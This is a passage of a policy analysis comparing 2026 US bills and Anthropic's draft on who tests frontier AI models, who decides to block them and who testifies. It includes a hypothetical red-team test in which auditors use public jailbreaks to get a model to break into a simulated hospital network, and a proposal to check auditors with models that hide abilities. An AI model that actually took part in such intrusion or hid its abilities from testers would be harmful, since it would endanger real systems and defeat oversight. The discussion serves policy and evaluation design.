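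Judges can't be relied on to spot the problem themselves. In *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, 133 participants read one sound and one unsound expert report and, on average, couldn't tell them apart. When they missed the flaws, they were less critical of reports from well-known institutions. A government testing body's name could therefore give a weak result more credibility than it deserves, unless the other side gets the prompts, the abandoned runs and every scored answer, and can afford someone to review them.

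## The 2026 US bills: who would test, decide and testify

If Congress regulates AI, it will have to decide whether the people who test models should also give evidence for one side, as crime laboratory analysts usually do. Lawmakers and one developer made competing proposals in 2026. The main ones would all have someone other than the developer check the most powerful models, but they differ on whether the checkers should work for the government and on who has to go to court when a check finds a problem. None of the proposals is law.

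### From one draft to several bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. Its subjects ranged from teacher training to cybersecurity, so as a single bill it could have gone to eight House committees. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, its drafters split it up instead. The House Science Committee approved its share of the resulting bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

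According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the draft would have given CAISI a basis in law and a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. But private auditors, called independent verification organisations, would have checked the developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". State attorneys general could have chosen to receive confidential information from the audits, and would have shared enforcement with the federal Attorney General.

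The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That is ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest rules. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the private auditors.

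Policy Gradients, a blog that supports the bill, describes two kinds of audit. Every large developer would hire an auditor to certify that the company follows its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. For the very largest developers, a licensed organisation would also judge whether the plan is good enough. In a dispute, the auditors would therefore mainly give evidence about the company's conduct, and they might know less than CAISI's or AISI's testers about what its model can do.

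The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). The July bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would let states keep stronger laws. The full text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

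Two stronger proposals have appeared since. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare both with Trahan's revision in *The strongest AI bills yet*. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but would leave the testing to private organisations.

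Anthropic wrote the remaining proposal and circulated it to lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. It would also rely on private evaluators, but they could certify themselves. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or audits | Private auditors | Licensed private auditors | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
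| Who decides | Courts, in cases that federal or state attorneys general bring | Commerce Secretary | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge |
| Who must show what | Attorneys general must prove a violation | Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" (July text) | Developer must obtain approval | Model must meet government standards | Commerce must prove an imminent catastrophic risk |
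| Developer's appeal | Defends itself in court | Probably ordinary court review | Probably ordinary court review | Probably ordinary court review | Contests the petition before any order |
| Effect on lawsuits | State attorneys general may receive confidential findings | Audit reports exempt from freedom-of-information requests | No special rule known | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against others | State courts can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
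| What protects the testers | Auditors work outside government, but the Commerce Secretary appoints CAISI's director | Auditors work outside government and are mostly immune from suits | Testers work outside government | No special protection known | Evaluators work outside government |
| Status on 5 December | Split up in the summer | July version in House committees, with Trahan's revision to follow | Announced 3 December | Not yet introduced | Circulated privately, with revisions promised |

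The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so a bad test result could not trigger the order. That keeps testers out of the dispute, but the department would have to wait for a serious incident outside testing before it could act.

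### A refusal under a licensing law

Suppose a developer wants to release a model called Heron. With Heron's safeguards on, a private auditor uses publicly known jailbreaks to try to make it break into a simulated hospital network. Heron succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, which gives a 95% interval for its true success rate of about 15% to 52%.

The developer has two reasonable objections. Nobody was watching the simulated network for intruders, as a real hospital's security staff might, and an older model already on sale also succeeded in 3 of 20 attempts. Even if the two models were equally capable, a gap of at least three successes would appear in roughly a third of such comparisons.

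A law like MONITOR would make the regulator's position fairly easy to defend. If its rules barred approval of any model that breaks into this network more than 10% of the time, the regulator would refuse to approve Heron, because Heron's whole interval is above 10%. The older model's score wouldn't help Heron.

The developer would then probably ask a federal court to overturn the refusal. Unless Congress wrote a special procedure, the judges would review the administrative record, including the auditor's report, and ask whether the regulator had acted reasonably. The auditor probably wouldn't testify in court. Its staff would be more likely to testify before the regulator, if the regulator held a hearing first. There, the developer's lawyers could ask why the auditor stopped at 20 attempts, and the developer might be the auditor's customer.

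The developer has the burden of proof, since a licence applicant is asking the government for something. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it is for the model that failed 12 of 40 trials against a limit of 25%. Under a licensing law, a regulator could keep that model off the market until the developer produced better evidence of compliance.

Most of the pressure on the auditor would therefore come before it reports. A company that can't sell its model until the auditor finishes has a strong reason to press for a quick pass, and an auditor that wants another contract has a reason to go along. Officials are biased toward refusal, because the public would blame them for approving a model that harmed someone but would seldom notice the benefits of one they refused.

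A licensing law would still give developers a formal decision they could challenge. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the company had no such decision to challenge. A refusal under MONITOR should come with reasons, which the developer could check against the auditor's report.

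### The same dispute under Anthropic's draft

Under Anthropic's draft, Heron's developer could release it without the government's approval. To stop the release, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that Heron posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and make its own detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator.

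Six successes in 20 wouldn't be enough, because they show only that Heron can sometimes break into a simulated hospital that nobody is guarding. The government would also have to show that someone is likely to use Heron against real hospitals soon, and that the damage would be catastrophic. The older model now helps the developer a great deal, because it has been on the market without a disaster, which suggests that Heron's release wouldn't cause one either.

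Commerce would need its own evidence, so it would probably ask CAISI to test Heron. A CAISI scientist would then become the government's expert witness in a case their own department had brought. The private evaluator might also testify, but mainly about what its staff did and saw.

This puts the pressure on CAISI after the dispute has begun. The department's lawyers would want the result that best supports "imminent" and "catastrophic". They might suggest switching off the safeguards, running 200 attempts or letting a skilled hacker help. Testers have good reasons to do each of these, but here they would be doing them to help win the case. The developer's lawyers could fairly say that CAISI had prepared its tests for the lawsuit.

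On the other hand, the scientist would face questions from a company that understands the tests and can afford its own experts, advantages that few defendants in the FBI hair cases had. The judge would also have to decide whose experts were right, which courts usually avoid doing when they review an agency's record.

Under the draft, unlike under a licensing law, the government also loses if tests can't show whether a model is dangerous. A government scientist who honestly reports that 12 failures in 40 trials are inconclusive would therefore help the other side, and would know this before writing the report.

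Both the July version of FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft require an imminent catastrophic risk, but they differ on who decides first. Under FRONTIER, Commerce could act on its own finding, and the developer would have to challenge it. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge before acting. That order could matter as much as the standard, because a month of litigation may be long enough for a model left on sale to do its damage or for one taken off the market to lose its customers.

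### Is Anthropic's draft too weak?

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. It would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

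Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects to a clause that requires the judge to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model on sale. The government must prove a catastrophic risk before it can win, so a defender of the clause could answer that the judge has already considered that harm. But then it is hard to see why a company's losses should count against an order at all.

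A better defence of the requirement to go to court is that Anthropic's experience could reasonably make it want a judge to hear the evidence first. In June Commerce took its models off the market without giving reasons, and in the Pentagon dispute the court that deferred more to the government ruled against the company. Hashim accepts that this experience led to the draft, but thinks Anthropic is protecting itself in a way that harms the public.

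Congress could keep the judge and drop the weaker parts. For example, it could let Commerce block a model for two weeks on its own authority, then require the department to prove its case in court to extend the block. That would address the danger of delay without giving officials an unlimited power to ban models.

Anthropic has already shifted its position since the leak. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation with independent safety tests and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also wanted outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to companies, which is close to what SAFE would give government evaluators.

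Critics have called other proposals weak too. LawAI opposed the Great American AI Act draft as written, but thought it would be an excellent first step with narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. FRONTIER's July version went some way towards that by limiting the ban on state rules to three subjects and adding the emergency power, as a supporter explained in *Congress moves at tech pace*.

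### The charge of regulatory capture

Other critics worry that the largest developers are shaping the rules to suit themselves. Opponents quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the Great American AI Act a "giveaway to the AI industry". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many people's fears about AI safety are genuine. But he says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that commercial interests also matter. OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper models, many of them Chinese, catch up.

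Costly rules can help large companies, which can spread the cost of an audit over more customers. FRONTIER limits this effect by covering only developers of very large models and placing its heaviest duties on the largest of them. It is therefore unlikely to burden a start-up that builds products on someone else's model, though it could burden a new rival that tries to train its own frontier model.

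OpenAI's support for FRONTIER doesn't show that the bill is weak. A company may want one national rule, expect its rivals to find compliance harder, or believe that the risks are real. OpenAI has also published its own framework, in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI couldn't block a model under this plan, and that a developer could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

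### Keeping the government out of routine testing

Private auditors have two clear advantages over a government tester. They don't work for the official who decides whether to block the model, and Congress doesn't have to pay for them. Private organisations may also pay enough to compete for the few people who can do the work.

They are also easier to bring to court. The Commerce Department's rules on testimony don't bind them, so an injured person's lawyers could subpoena an auditor without asking the department's permission. A judge could still excuse auditors whom neither side has hired from giving opinions, but they could describe what they did. FRONTIER's protections don't change this much, because immunity from being sued doesn't excuse anyone from being a witness. According to PolicyRisk, the July bill would shield auditors from most lawsuits over harms they assess, except when their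 wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

FRONTIER would also exempt audit reports from the Freedom of Information Act. That would stop a journalist or a victim's family from obtaining the government's copy under the Act, but it wouldn't by itself prevent a judge from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy.

A private report would be harder to use as evidence than a government one. The hearsay exception for official findings covers public bodies, so it probably wouldn't apply. The exception for routine business records might apply if the auditor wrote such reports regularly and the judge trusted them. Either side could also attack an unfavorable report by pointing to the auditor's commercial interests.

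The main weakness is how auditors are paid. The Grenfell inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, which manufacturers paid to test their products, had wanted to accommodate existing customers at the expense of rigour. Licensing should help if someone checks the auditors' work, because an auditor that approves everything could then lose its licence. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists who licenses the auditors and who pays them among the questions to watch in the next Congress. Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own.

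The Federation of American Scientists has proposed an independent clearinghouse for AI evaluations because companies currently choose the vendors who assess them. If the clearinghouse picked the auditor for each model and paid the fee from a fund to which every developer contributed, it could remove much of the financial pressure on auditors, who wouldn't lose a customer by failing a model. The clearinghouse would still have to be independent of the developers that financed it, and the government would need enough expertise to understand the results.

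Private auditing may begin before Congress settles these questions. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Under such a system, CAISI could check the auditors instead, for instance by giving them models with hidden abilities and recording how often the auditors find those abilities. Its scientists could then tell a court how reliable an auditor is without having tested the disputed model themselves. But if CAISI stopped running its own tests, it would soon lose the skill needed to judge other people's tests.

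### Safeguards from older regulators

The nuclear regulator separates staff who argue a case from those who decide it. Bills that use private auditors partly achieve this separation because the testers work outside government. Such a rule matters most for SAFE, under which government evaluators would test models against government standards and the Commerce Secretary could then block the models. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" but doesn't mention separating the evaluators from the officials who decide.

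SAFE gives testers a legal right of access, which CAISI and AISI lack. Evaluators placed inside a company therefore wouldn't need to worry about being denied the next model after an unwelcome finding. They might still grow friendly with the engineers they sit beside, so rotating them between companies would help.

None of the proposals is known to copy the ban that keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of damages suits. SAFE would probably increase demand for test evidence, because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Its evaluators would often be the best witnesses to what a developer knew. Unless the bill changed the Commerce Department's rules on testimony, the department's lawyers could keep the evaluators from testifying for the victims.

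Protection from political pressure gets little attention in the bills. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary appoints the director and could normally dismiss them too. FRONTIER depends heavily on its new under secretary, but the July bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, as a critic noted in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

Congress can't fix this simply by forbidding dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove the sole head of a powerful agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An official who can ban models would be hard to protect for the same reason. Congress probably has more room to protect someone who only runs tests and publishes the results, which is an argument for giving different people the jobs of testing models and banning them.

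It would be simpler for a bill to require a testing body to publish a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed. Since June, when White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing, outsiders have had little way to compare its findings with the government's decisions. FRONTIER's exemption for audit reports works against publication, although it encourages developers to be open with the government.

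### Prospects

The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Obernolte had hoped for a FRONTIER hearing in November. Lieu wants Congress to pass his shutdown bill before the end of the session, and he is drafting another bill on testing and audits.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). President Trump could veto a bill. He prefers what he calls "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 senators from outside their ranks. The three newest bills have only one Republican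 sponsor among them, who backs SAFE.
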